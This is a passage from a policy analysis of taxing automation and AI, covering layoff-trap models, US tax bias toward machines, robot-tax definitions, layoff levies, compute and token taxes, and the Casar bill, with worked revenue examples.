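Here s is the saving per task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises. The lost spending per task is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace.

In one set of illustrative figures, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages. With a wage of 100, the saving is 70 and the lost spending is 35. If there are seven firms and k is 100, the results per 100 of original wages are:

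| | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit compared with no automation | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Workers' lost income | 45.5 | 24.5 |

A corrective tax would charge each firm for the losses it causes its rivals, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or 30 here (six-sevenths of 35). It would double the cost of the AI from 30 to 60 and reduce automation to 35%. This tax is many times higher than those in the other models.

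Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that most alternatives to an automation tax leave the incentive to automate unchanged. A profit tax takes the same share of profits at every level of automation, so it does not change which level is most profitable. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending but does not alter what a firm gains from one more layoff. Agreements between firms fail because each member gains by breaking them. Retraining, wage insurance and profit sharing help by replacing some of the lost spending, but they do not close the gap completely unless displaced workers recover all of their lost income.

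### Does the trap fit a real economy?

The size of the corrective tax depends heavily on λ and η. These are the results for seven firms and a wage of 100:

| Share of income spent on the industry's products | Share of lost wages replaced | Corrective tax per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30 |
| 50% | 90% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 6 |
| 5% | 30% | 3 |

No real industry is likely to receive half of its workers' income, and a firm that exports most of its output depends very little on domestic wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-industry model understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. That is right for a national government, which should count lost spending in every industry, but it should then also count what happens to the money firms save through layoffs.

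In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and money paid for AI is never spent again. In an extension where owners spend half their profits on the industry's products, as workers do with their wages, firms in the example automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, still far above 35%. But payments for AI and its installation still count as lost in the extension, although in reality engineers and suppliers spend that money too. The trap is therefore more plausible in a country that imports AI, because the money goes abroad, than in one that makes it.

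Firms in the basic model sell the same quantity after the layoffs, so a fall in spending lowers the price, and customers gain much of what firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure of welfare understates this gain when AI raises output, and the same objection applies to the basic model. The real waste is the time displaced workers spend idle, which depends on how quickly they find jobs.

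A central bank can also respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Auclert and Rognlie show that the effect of inequality on total output depends on monetary policy. If the central bank can restore spending, the trap is much weaker. It is most dangerous when interest rates are already close to zero and cannot fall much further.

In the model, firms in a crowded market automate too much, and more capable AI makes this worse. A monopolist does not over-automate, because it bears the full loss of spending by the workers it replaces. But if some competitors are foreign, a tax in one country may move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest charging importers too, as some governments do for carbon emissions.

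They expect the clearest sign of the trap to be falling profits across an industry that is laying off many people, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and bank back offices. Too few workers have been displaced so far for them to expect to see this, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability that may never become large enough to detect. A government could reasonably prepare a tax for such a slump, but the evidence does not support charging 30% of a wage today.

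### How US taxes favour machines over workers

In the example, the machine that costs 90 can leave the country worse off if the worker pays tax and cannot find another job. Suppose the worker costs the firm 100, of which the government collects 30, and would not work for less than 70. Replacing the worker saves the firm 10 but costs the government 30. The country has spent 90 on a machine to save time that the worker valued at 70.

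Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that this happens often in the United States. They estimate an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5% to 33.5%. The labour rate includes payroll tax of 15.3%, income tax of about 10% for most workers, and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous write-offs caused about half of that decline.

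In their model the best rates are almost the reverse, 18.2% for labour and 26.7% for capital. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4%, the labour share by 0.78 percentage points, and welfare by the equivalent of a 0.38% rise in people's spending. At these rates there is no reason to tax automation separately, as Diamond and Mirrlees would expect.

If Congress will not change existing tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a 10.15% automation tax on tasks that people do relatively well. The tax would stop automation that saves less than the tax adds. A machine that costs 95 would no longer replace a worker who costs 100, but one that costs 60 still would. They call the first case "so-so automation" because it displaces a worker and adds little output. The tax would raise employment by 1.14%. Raising it to 12.9% and cutting the general tax on capital from 10% to 8.4% would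 improve the results slightly, because cheaper equipment helps in tasks that machines already do well.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this analysis leaves out what people do after a machine replaces them. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout may produce something more valuable elsewhere. If so, the country gains 10, as in the original example. The two sides therefore disagree less about tax theory than about how many displaced people find work, and at what pay.

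### Write-offs under current law

Acemoglu and colleagues' 10% rate is out of date. Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct much or all of the price of equipment in the year of purchase, and deducting all of it is called full expensing. The 2017 reform allowed full expensing from 2018 to 2022, after which the deductible share fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored full expensing for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, and also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States. The 5% estimate reflects full expensing and a 21% corporate tax rate, so it is a better guide to current law.

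Full expensing removes corporate tax on the normal return. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $100,000 that brings in $108,000 a year later and is then worthless, which gives investors just the 8% return they require. At a 21% tax rate, deducting the price saves the firm $21,000 now, and the firm owes $22,680 on the income next year. At 8% interest, that is worth $21,000 today, so the investment bears no net tax. If the machine instead brings in $130,000, the firm pays about $4,300 in today's money, which is 21% of the economic rent.

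Borrowing to buy a machine can turn the tax on it into a subsidy, because the firm deducts the interest as well as the machine's cost. Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax rate on a debt-financed machine with full expensing at roughly the lender's tax rate minus the company's. They estimate the lender's rate at 16.8%, so a company rate of 21% gives a subsidy of about 4%.

Michel is right that expensing alone does not favour machines over wages within the corporate tax. The bias towards machines comes from payroll and income taxes on wages, which have no equivalent for a machine that earns only the normal return.

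### Changing existing taxes instead

A government that wants to reduce the tax bias toward automation can make write-offs less generous or lower the tax on wages. In Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, Acemoglu and colleagues focus particularly on reducing bonus depreciation.

Without bonus depreciation, a company would deduct the price of a $100,000 computer system over six tax years. The deductions would still save it $21,000 in tax, but at 8% interest the delay would reduce the value of that saving to about $18,400. Ending bonus depreciation would therefore be similar to a 2.6% tax on the price, which is within Costinot and Werning's range for a robot tax, and it would not require a legal definition of a robot.

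However, ending write-offs would also raise the cost of equipment that makes workers more productive, such as a hospital scanner or a delivery van. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that compared US counties by how much their industries gained from bonus depreciation. Employment rose by 2% in counties that gained more, with no change in wages. Some of this increase may have come at other counties' expense, but the study is a reason not to assume that write-offs destroy jobs. Firms that subscribe to an AI service can deduct the fees as they pay them, so ending write-offs would affect them only if the supplier passed on the higher cost of its servers.

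The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* that governments should first remove the tax system's biases against workers, such as the social security contributions that US employers pay. Cutting these would make it cheaper to employ people in every occupation, including those that AI does not threaten.

The difficulty with cutting payroll taxes is the cost. US payroll taxes raise about $1.7 trillion a year at a combined rate of 15.3%, so each percentage point cut would cost about $110 billion. Congress could limit the cut to low-paid workers, but it would still need to replace the lost revenue. Rajan suggests a token tax that starts low and rises gradually to narrow the gap when governments are short of money.

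ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* argues that any charge on the use of AI would hurt small firms most, because large technology companies can absorb higher prices. Census figures cited by Rajan show that 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in May 2026, against 37% of those with at least 250. But harm to small firms is as much a reason to exempt them as to have no tax.

Withdrawing bonus depreciation is the better first step for a ministry that wants to discourage marginal automation without creating a new tax. Lowering payroll tax does more for employment but worsens the revenue problem unless another tax replaces the lost revenue.

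### Finding out which case applies

A ministry can use data it already holds, or could collect, to decide which argument fits its economy.

| What to measure | Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers' pay two or three years later, from tax records | Close to their old pay | No automation tax |
| Displaced workers' pay by age, from tax records | Older workers never recover, younger ones avoid the occupation | A small tax that ends when the older workers retire |
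| Household spending after a layoff, from surveys or bank data | A sharp cut, then a recovery | Wage insurance, or a temporary tax if the government cannot afford it |
| Pay at each level of the pay scale, from tax records | The largest losses among the low-paid | A small tax based on Costinot and Werning's formulas |
| Cost savings when firms replace workers, from company surveys | Small savings and many layoffs | Less generous write-offs, lower payroll tax or an automation tax |
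| Profits in competitive industries with many layoffs, from company accounts | Falling profits despite lower costs | The layoff trap's larger tax |

These findings can be true at the same time. Well-paid workers with savings may cope with a layoff in one industry while low-paid workers in another cannot. A tax on all AI would treat both industries alike.

The arguments about workers who never recover have the most support from past automation. Many telephone operators never recovered after mechanical switches replaced them, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have consistently suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. If AI has the same effect, there is a reasonable case for a small temporary tax, but a stronger one for supporting the workers directly.

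### What the recommended rates would raise

Almost all of these taxes would raise little money. Suppose firms spend $500 billion a year on equipment and software that replace workers, and that a tax does not reduce that spending.

| Model | Tax rate | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% | $5 billion to $18.5 billion |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade | 5.1% | $25.5 billion |
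| Beraja and Zorzi, at its peak | 7% | $35 billion |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 10.15% | $51 billion |

These amounts are overestimates, because the taxes would discourage some of the spending and Acemoglu and colleagues would tax only some tasks. Even so, the largest is less than a sixth of the roughly $330 billion a year at risk if AI permanently replaced one American worker in ten. Raising the $330 billion from the same spending would take a rate of 66%, more than six times the highest rate in the table.

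The layoff trap is the exception. With the illustrative figures above, the corrective tax is 30 per automated task, which equals the tax on a wage of 100 at a 30% rate. The government would replace all the wage tax it lost on each job, and fewer jobs would be lost. But if workers spent only 5% of their income on the industry's products, the corrective tax would be 3 and would replace only a tenth of the lost wage tax.

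Even a small tax can reduce or increase inequality, depending on how the government spends the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models taxes on capital, including robots and computing power. In the short run, inequality falls most when the government pays the revenue out equally to everyone. It falls less when the revenue subsidises labour, and rises when it subsidises AI. A finance ministry that wants a robot tax to help workers should therefore decide how to spend the revenue before it sets the rate, and should expect to fund most of its transition support from other taxes.

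## Drafting a robot tax or a layoff levy

A legislature that wants to tax automation has to define what makes a firm owe the tax. It can tax firms that buy machines, dismiss workers, or pay low wages relative to their sales. This choice determines how firms can avoid the tax, so drafters need to make it before they decide who pays, how much and for how long.

### What counts as a robot

The ISO 8373 standard defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. This covers a welding arm but not software. South Korea instead lists the equipment that qualifies for its automation tax relief. The list quoted in Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026) includes robot controllers and automatic warehouses, but also printers, modems and software for managing orders and sales.

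In *Navigating the future of work*, Ahn (2024) proposes taxing companies that use AI or robots capable of making decisions autonomously. The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025), a bill still in committee, defines "technology" most broadly, with an open-ended list that includes machinery, AI algorithms and computer applications.

| Definition | Industrial arm | Spreadsheet | Rented AI agent |
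|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8373 | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea's list | Yes | Perhaps, if it manages orders | No, because the firm buys nothing |
| Autonomous decisions | Not if it repeats a fixed programme | No | Yes |
| New York bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ahn suggests that governments may have to give robots legal personhood to tax them. That seems unnecessary, since a government can charge the company that uses the robot.

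AI agents are hard to tax even under the broadest definition. If an agent takes over a fifth of the work of six claims handlers, it does 1.2 jobs' worth of work, but no single job has disappeared. The six people have 4.8 jobs' worth of work left, so the firm dismisses one and gives the remaining four-fifths of that person's work to the others. A tax inspector could blame the dismissal on technology, while the firm could call it a reorganisation. If a handler instead retires and the firm does not hire a successor, there is no dismissal.

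### Charging for the machine

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in an interview with the news site Quartz in February 2017. He said that if a robot replaced a factory worker who did $50,000 worth of work, governments should tax the robot at a similar level to the worker. At a 30% tax rate, that would be $15,000 a year. In the same month the European Parliament rejected a tax on robot owners. In 2024 Pasquale Tridico, a member of the Parliament who wants a tax on AI across Europe, admitted he was unsure how to design one, according to Bloomberg Government.

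South Korea went further, though by reducing a subsidy. Since 2002 its firms had been able to subtract part of the price of automation equipment from their corporate tax bills. In August 2017 The Korea Times reported that the government planned to extend this expiring tax credit at lower rates. Many newspapers called the plan the world's first robot tax.

| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
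|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

For a medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots, the credit fell from $5,000 to $3,000. The government wanted to help small firms compete with large ones, not slow automation. Even large firms still received a subsidy for buying robots.

Braun and four colleagues compared robot installations in South Korean and Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. After the cut, South Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year relative to Japanese ones. Within South Korea, installations fell most in industries where the cut affected the most firms.

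A 30% fall is surprisingly large for a price increase of about 2%. Braun cites a study in which abolishing a 40% bonus depreciation, a change of nearly the same value, reduced investment by 17% to 20%. Other events may explain part of the difference. Installations began falling in 2017, when firms that expected a lower credit had a reason to buy early. The government also cut credits for research and safety equipment and raised other taxes. With a second statistical method, the fall was not statistically significant. The credit cut probably reduced robot purchases, but the 30% estimate is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a similar tax elsewhere.

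The effect on jobs was smaller. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, says in summary that employment rose at affected firms, but the detailed results show no significant change on average. Firms with easy access to finance increased their headcount by about 4%, but their wage bills did not rise measurably, so Braun infers that they mostly hired low-paid workers. The government therefore probably gained little wage tax. Firms short of finance cut their investment and did not add workers.

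Firms with easy access to finance also increased their sales by about 6%, which Braun takes as a sign that the credit had encouraged them to buy too many robots. This supports ending a subsidy for robots, but it doesn't show that a tax on unsubsidised robots would help. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) instead calls for raising the credit to 10%, arguing that South Korea cannot count on fast productivity growth from AI.

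In the United States, an October 2025 report by Senate Democrats proposed a robot tax on companies that use AI to expand automation. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, accepts that a company might keep a worker to avoid the tax, but argues that American prosperity came from embracing innovation. According to the Tax Foundation, a report by Sanders recommends ending the full deduction for equipment and adding excise taxes on automation technology. Only the excise taxes would need a definition of a robot.

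### Charging for the dismissal

A layoff levy does not require valuing machines, and the principle is popular. In a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group, cited by Ramzanali, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

New York's robot tax bill would charge a company for each employee whose position it replaces with technology. The one-time charge would equal the state and local taxes that the company and the employee paid on the employee's final year of wages. It would exclude federal taxes, which are the larger part of the taxes on those wages. The bill has been in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

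Another New York proposal, the workforce stabilization act, would require certain businesses to assess the impact of AI before introducing it. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025), it would also add a tax of 2% of business income for certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that displace more than a set number of employees. An earlier version listed by the New York State Senate set the number at fifteen. At that threshold, a company with $50 million of income would owe nothing for displacing fifteen people but $1 million for displacing sixteen. A company could spread its layoffs over two years to stay within the limit, and one without profits would owe nothing.

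Both proposals require someone to establish why a worker lost a job. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file mass layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" caused the cuts, as The Daily Dot's *When does the AI tax come about?* (2025) reports. Employers owe no extra tax for ticking the box today, but a levy of thousands of dollars per worker would give them good reason to leave it empty. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* raises the same doubt about federal bills that would require employers to report AI layoffs.

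Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids having to decide whether AI caused a layoff. American states pay for benefits mainly through a payroll tax on employers, and they generally charge a higher rate to employers whose former workers claim more benefits, a system known as experience rating. If a firm lays off 20 people who each draw $5,500, and the state recovers the full cost over three years, the firm pays about $37,000 a year in extra tax. It pays the same whether it replaced the workers with AI, moved the work abroad or lost a customer.

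States do not recover the full cost from every employer. They cap the tax rate, so a firm already at the maximum can lay off more people without paying more. They also tax only part of each worker's pay, in some states the first $7,000 a year. Independent contractors are usually not covered, and new employers start on a standard rate because they have no record.

A state could raise the cap and the taxable pay before creating a separate levy. It could also reward firms that cut hours instead of jobs. In Connecticut's shared work programme, staff work shorter hours and draw partial benefits. CBIA's *State Budget Adjustments Hike Spending, Skirt Guardrails*, from the state's main business association, describes a 2026 change that stops the state from counting these benefits against employers when unemployment is high.

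### Comparing wages with sales

Connecticut has taken the first legislative step towards a tax triggered by falling payroll. Governor Ned Lamont signed the measure in May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to his office's *Governor Lamont Signs FY 2027 State Budget* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-68* (2026) requires the state budget office to design a yearly surcharge on employers with a "productivity gap", meaning that their Connecticut payroll falls materially while their revenue holds steady or rises. The plan, due by 1 January 2027, must include a formula for the rate. The proceeds would pay for retraining and similar programmes.

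No employer owes the surcharge yet. The original bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Connecticut Workforce and a Productivity Gap Surcharge* (2026), would have let the budget office put its plan into effect if legislators did not act by July 2027. The final law has no such provision, so the legislature would have to vote again for the plan to take effect.

The law does not define a "material" fall in payroll, but it treats a workforce as stable if headcount and payroll stay at or above 95% of their three-year average. If the budget office used that test for the surcharge and averaged the three previous years, an employer that cut its payroll by a fifth would fail for three years and then pass, because its average would have fallen too. An employer that cut headcount and payroll by 2.5% every year would never fail, although after ten years it would have 22% fewer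 staff.

The plan must also exempt extra revenue that an employer earns by giving a stable workforce better technology. Read literally, this means that if such an employer's revenue rose from an average of $50 million to $60 million, the state could never tax the additional $10 million. Many growing companies could claim that software helped them, so the exemption could easily cost more than the surcharge raises.

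Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues in CT Mirror that payroll can fall because demand weakens, work moves to contractors or a company reorganises. She expects firms to manage their staffing to stay just inside the limit. CBIA's *‘Productivity Tax’ Resurfaces in Budget Bill* (2026) objects that the definitions give state agencies enormous discretion. These are fair criticisms of the trigger, but they don't show that displaced workers need no support.

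A tax on all firms with low wages relative to sales would be even cruder. A fuel wholesaler with $100 million in sales might pay $3 million in wages, because most of its revenue goes on fuel. A law firm with the same sales might pay $50 million. Neither figure shows how much the firm has automated. The legislature could subtract purchases from sales first, but it would have to exclude AI fees from the subtraction, or a firm that replaced its staff with rented AI would appear to have automated very little.

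### Setting the payer, the rate and the duration

A tax's rate determines whether it can replace lost revenue or only discourage layoffs that barely save money. Suppose a New York company with $3 million in profit replaces 20 workers who earn $100,000 each. The AI costs $20,000 a year per job, so the company saves $1.6 million a year. Suppose also that state and local taxes on each wage come to $8,000.

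| Design | Charge | Share of first year's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% tax on $400,000 of equipment, like South Korea's cut | $8,000 once | 0.5% |
| 2% of business income | $92,000 | 6% |
| Unemployment insurance with full cost recovery | $110,000 over three years | 7% |
| New York's robot tax bill | $160,000 once | 10% |
| Gates's 2017 proposal, at a 30% tax rate | $600,000 a year | 38% |

Only Gates's proposal would replace the wage tax. The others would not stop the company from automating, though they could affect the decision where AI saves little. If AI saved only $5,000 a job, New York's $8,000 charge would exceed the first year's saving. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) find that the best long-run robot tax is zero in their model of the US economy, because the loss of investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution.

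Employers would pay all of these charges but could pass them on through higher prices or lower pay. A layoff levy also makes hiring riskier. If a firm expects to automate one in five new jobs, an $8,000 levy adds $1,600 to the expected cost of each hire. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge large AI companies instead, so it would not penalise employers for having hired people. Rep. Greg Casar's office announced the bill in August (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

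That bill also offers a way to set the duration. Its rates start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, and rise with unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Legislators could design a layoff levy the same way, but it would then charge firms more for dismissals in a recession, when they are weakest. Choi and Connell argue, in a paper featured on TaxProf Blog (2026), that any fixed policy is fragile because nobody yet knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. An expiry date would at least force legislators to review the evidence again.

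### How firms could avoid each tax

Each way of avoiding these taxes would leave signs in data that governments already collect or could collect.

| What firms do | Taxes this avoids | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hiring and let staff leave | Layoff levy | Fewer hires and vacancies in exposed occupations, with normal dismissals |
| Move work to contractors or another state | Layoff levy | Lower payroll, but higher payments to contractors or affiliates elsewhere |
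| Relabel or rent equipment | Robot tax | A sudden switch from taxed to untaxed equipment or to subscriptions |
| Start a new firm with few staff | Layoff levy and payroll test | Young firms with a growing share of sales but a small share of wages |
| Stay just below a threshold | Any tax with a cut-off | Unusually many firms reporting fifteen displaced workers or 95% of past payroll |

South Korean firms do not seem to have replaced robots with software to keep their tax relief. Their investment in physical assets fell, while investment in intangible assets, which include software, did not change significantly. But AI agents make the switch easier, because a firm can rent one without buying equipment.

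South Korea also denies the higher credit to small companies that belong to a large business group, so a conglomerate cannot qualify by splitting itself up. A layoff levy could similarly treat affiliated firms as one employer. It could also charge a client that cancels a large staffing contract.

Ownership rules would not cover an independent start-up that does the work of 100 people with ten. It has never dismissed anyone and has no past payroll to compare with. Under the New York bill, an established rival that cut its staff from 100 to 50 would owe $400,000, while the start-up would owe nothing. If such start-ups become common, an employer-side tax will mostly fall on companies that still have workers to dismiss, and a government would need to tax AI use or profits to collect from the rest.

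## Taxing compute and tokens

A start-up that has never dismissed anyone can escape a layoff levy, but it still has to pay for AI. Governments could tax the processing power behind AI (a compute tax) or its use (a token tax) without finding out why anyone lost a job. They would have to measure AI instead, and most of the quantities they could measure fall as the technology improves.

### What a government could measure

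Public debate often treats compute taxes and token taxes as the same thing. For example, *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, assumes that a compute tax would probably count tokens. Different companies count chips, electricity and tokens, often in different countries, so the choice of what to tax largely decides which government can collect.

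| Base | Who measures it | Where the government collects | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers and importers | Where the buyer installs them | Each new chip does more work |
| Chip-hours or operations | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | Where the data centre is | Better algorithms need fewer operations |
| Electricity | Power companies | Where the data centre is | More efficient chips, cooling and algorithms |
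| Tokens | AI companies, or the cloud companies that run their models | Where the user is | Falling prices, if the tax is a share of the price |
| Revenue from model use | AI companies, in their accounts | Where the customer is, or where the company books the sale | Falling prices, and bundling AI with other products |

Chips are the easiest to count, because few companies make the advanced ones and customs officers can check imports. But the owner pays only once and can install the next batch abroad. A fixed charge per chip also becomes a smaller tax on each unit of work as chips improve. If the charge is $1,000 and a new chip does four times as much work, the tax per unit falls by three-quarters.

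A charge on chip-hours or operations follows use more closely. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a University of Oxford paper, that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether they are training or running a model. The tax office would depend on those records and could demand them only from data centres in its own country.

Electricity is the simplest base to administer because it is already metered. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill in August 2026 to charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. Raising the $330 billion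 at risk if AI permanently replaced one American worker in ten would take nearly $1.90 per kilowatt-hour from the same electricity, more than twenty times what Finnish businesses pay for power. Meters also cannot distinguish electricity used for AI from electricity used for email or video streaming.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators instead. Leddy reports that Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee set out the idea in August, and *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) covers the proposals that followed in October. Receipts are easy to identify when an operator rents out servers. A company that runs its own models in its own data centre may have no such receipts, so the law would have to put a value on the computing it supplies to itself.

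Tokens and revenue from model use are the only tax bases in the table that would raise any money for a country that imports all its AI. Its government could tax what companies and residents pay to use the models, even if all the chips are abroad.

### How cheaper AI shrinks the tax

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations, partly because algorithms keep improving. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the operations. A tax on operations would fall by half, although the model replaces just as much human work as before. They argue that a token tax would stay the same.

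That is true only if the tax is a fixed amount per token. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the price. If competition forces the developer to pass on its lower costs, the price and the tax both fall by half.

A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens sell for $10, but a 200% tax if the price falls to 50 cents. Developers could also reduce their bill by fitting more text into each token, since each company decides how its models split text. The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others, so speakers of some languages would pay more for the same answer.

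A percentage tax is therefore safer, but its revenue would follow total spending on AI, not the amount of work that AI does. If the price halves, revenue stays level if usage doubles but falls by a quarter if usage grows by only 50%.

### The proposed rates

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that the government tax revenue from model use at 3% and redistribute the proceeds. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called the tax a reasonable solution, though not in his own economic interest.

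Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a 10% surcharge on token charges. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he proposes that the government start the tax now and keep the proceeds in a fund outside the normal budget, reserved by law for displaced workers. Congress could work out the form of support later, when it knows which industries have lost jobs. DuckDuckGo says it would support such a bill and pay the tax.

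Weinberg chose a 10% surcharge because he puts employers' payroll taxes at about that rate. But the same rate raises less revenue when the AI costs much less than the worker. If a worker costs an employer 100, including a 10% payroll tax, the tax raises about 9. A 10% surcharge on AI that does the job for 40 raises 4.

Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, has backed a tax on computing power, which Reason Foundation connects with his support for a universal basic income. Neither its article nor Michel's for the Cato Institute gives a tax rate, so neither supports a revenue estimate. The labour-law blog OnLabor reports that Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater have called for consumption taxes on tokens and robots. It describes the price of a token as a wage for machine labour.

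### How the Casar bill would work

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most detailed proposal, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on 6 August 2026. The bill was referred to two House committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, describes two calculations in its summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

1. The token amount is the market value of all the tokens a company processes, multiplied by the token rate.
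2. The transaction amount is what customers pay for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, multiplied by the transaction rate.

The company owes the larger of the token amount and the transaction amount. Suppose it sells $10 billion of AI services and processes tokens with a market value of $12 billion. At the starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions, the token amount is $240 million and the transaction amount is $300 million, so it owes $300 million. If it also gave away enough AI to raise the market value of its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe the token amount of $400 million. At these rates, the token amount is larger only when the tokens' market value is more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue.

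In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar says he used both tokens and revenue to stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing the definition of a token. Three months earlier, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), he had proposed counting tokens and computing power. Replacing computing power with revenue was sensible, because auditors already check revenue. The token measure still catches companies that bundle AI with other products and report little AI revenue.

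Under the bill, both rates would rise by formula once the U-4 unemployment rate passes 5%. U-4 is an official measure that includes people who want work but have stopped looking because they think there is none. The tax would apply to transactions starting a year after enactment. The bill excludes some research and non-profit uses, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

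Unemployment is a poor trigger for a tax meant to replace lost wage tax. A lawyer who moves from a $200,000 job to a $90,000 one costs the government a lot of revenue but does not raise U-4. Someone who retires early does not raise it either. A banking crisis would raise U-4 and the tax rate even if AI had nothing to do with it. The trigger fits the spending better, since the money is for public jobs.

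Casar's earlier article mentions another model, the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone service for low-income households. Regulators adjust the fee on telephone companies every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs. An AI levy set the same way would keep up with the cost of support, but if the tax base shrank, the rate would rise and encourage more avoidance.

### What a levy raises from one job

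In the stylised example used to compare abstaining, importing and hosting, a job costs the employer 100 and yields 30 in tax. If AI costing 40 replaces the worker, and the worker finds no other job, the government collects only 12, from a 20% tax on the employer's saving of 60.

A 3% levy on the AI fee raises 1.2. If the employer bears it and can deduct it from profit, profit tax falls by 0.24, so total revenue rises by 0.96, to about 13. Each percentage point of levy adds 0.32, so Weinberg's 10% levy would add 3.2, and raising the missing 18 would take a rate of about 56%. At that rate the employer would pay 62.5 for the AI, including 22.5 in levy, plus 7.5 in profit tax.

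The necessary rate falls quickly if displaced workers find new jobs. If a share r of them find jobs that cost the new employer 70, each of which yields 21 in tax, the levy has to be

(18 − 21r) / 32

With half of them re-employed, the rate is 23%. Once about 86% have found work, no levy is necessary.

The answer also changes with the incidence of the levy, here for workers who find no other job:

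| Who bears the levy | Revenue without a levy | Extra revenue from 3% | Rate needed to collect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer, from its profit | 12 | 0.96 | 56% |
| A foreign supplier, from its margin | 12 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Customers, because competition passes on all costs and savings | 0 | 1.2 | 75% |

A foreign supplier is most likely to bear the levy when it already charges as much as employers will pay. In the earlier example, employers could hire displaced workers for 70, so the supplier's fee could not exceed 70. If the fee is at that limit, a 3% levy comes out of the supplier's margin, and the government collects 2.1 that would otherwise go abroad. An importing country therefore has a better case for a levy when a few suppliers dominate than when suppliers compete and AI is cheap.

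The levy raises much less revenue as prices fall. If the fee dropped from 40 to 4, a 3% levy would add about 0.1. The employer's saving would grow to 96 and profit tax to 19.2, as long as competition did not force the employer to pass the saving on to customers. To recover the other 10.8, the levy would have to be nearly 340%.

The national figures are just as small at the rates politicians have proposed. If US GDP is $29 trillion and the labour share is 57%, a tenth of US workers earn about $1.65 trillion. If AI did their work for 40% of that cost, its suppliers would receive $660 billion. A 3% levy on that would raise about $20 billion, or 6% of the $330 billion of federal revenue at risk, and a 10% levy would raise $66 billion. Both figures leave out the reduction in profit tax.

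Low rates also save few jobs. If a worker costs 100, a 3% levy changes the employer's decision only when the AI costs between 97 and 100, and a 10% levy only when it costs between 91 and 100. A 56% levy would protect any job for which AI costs more than 64, but not the job in this example. Casar hopes his tax will encourage employers to keep people, but at 2% or 3% it would rarely do so.

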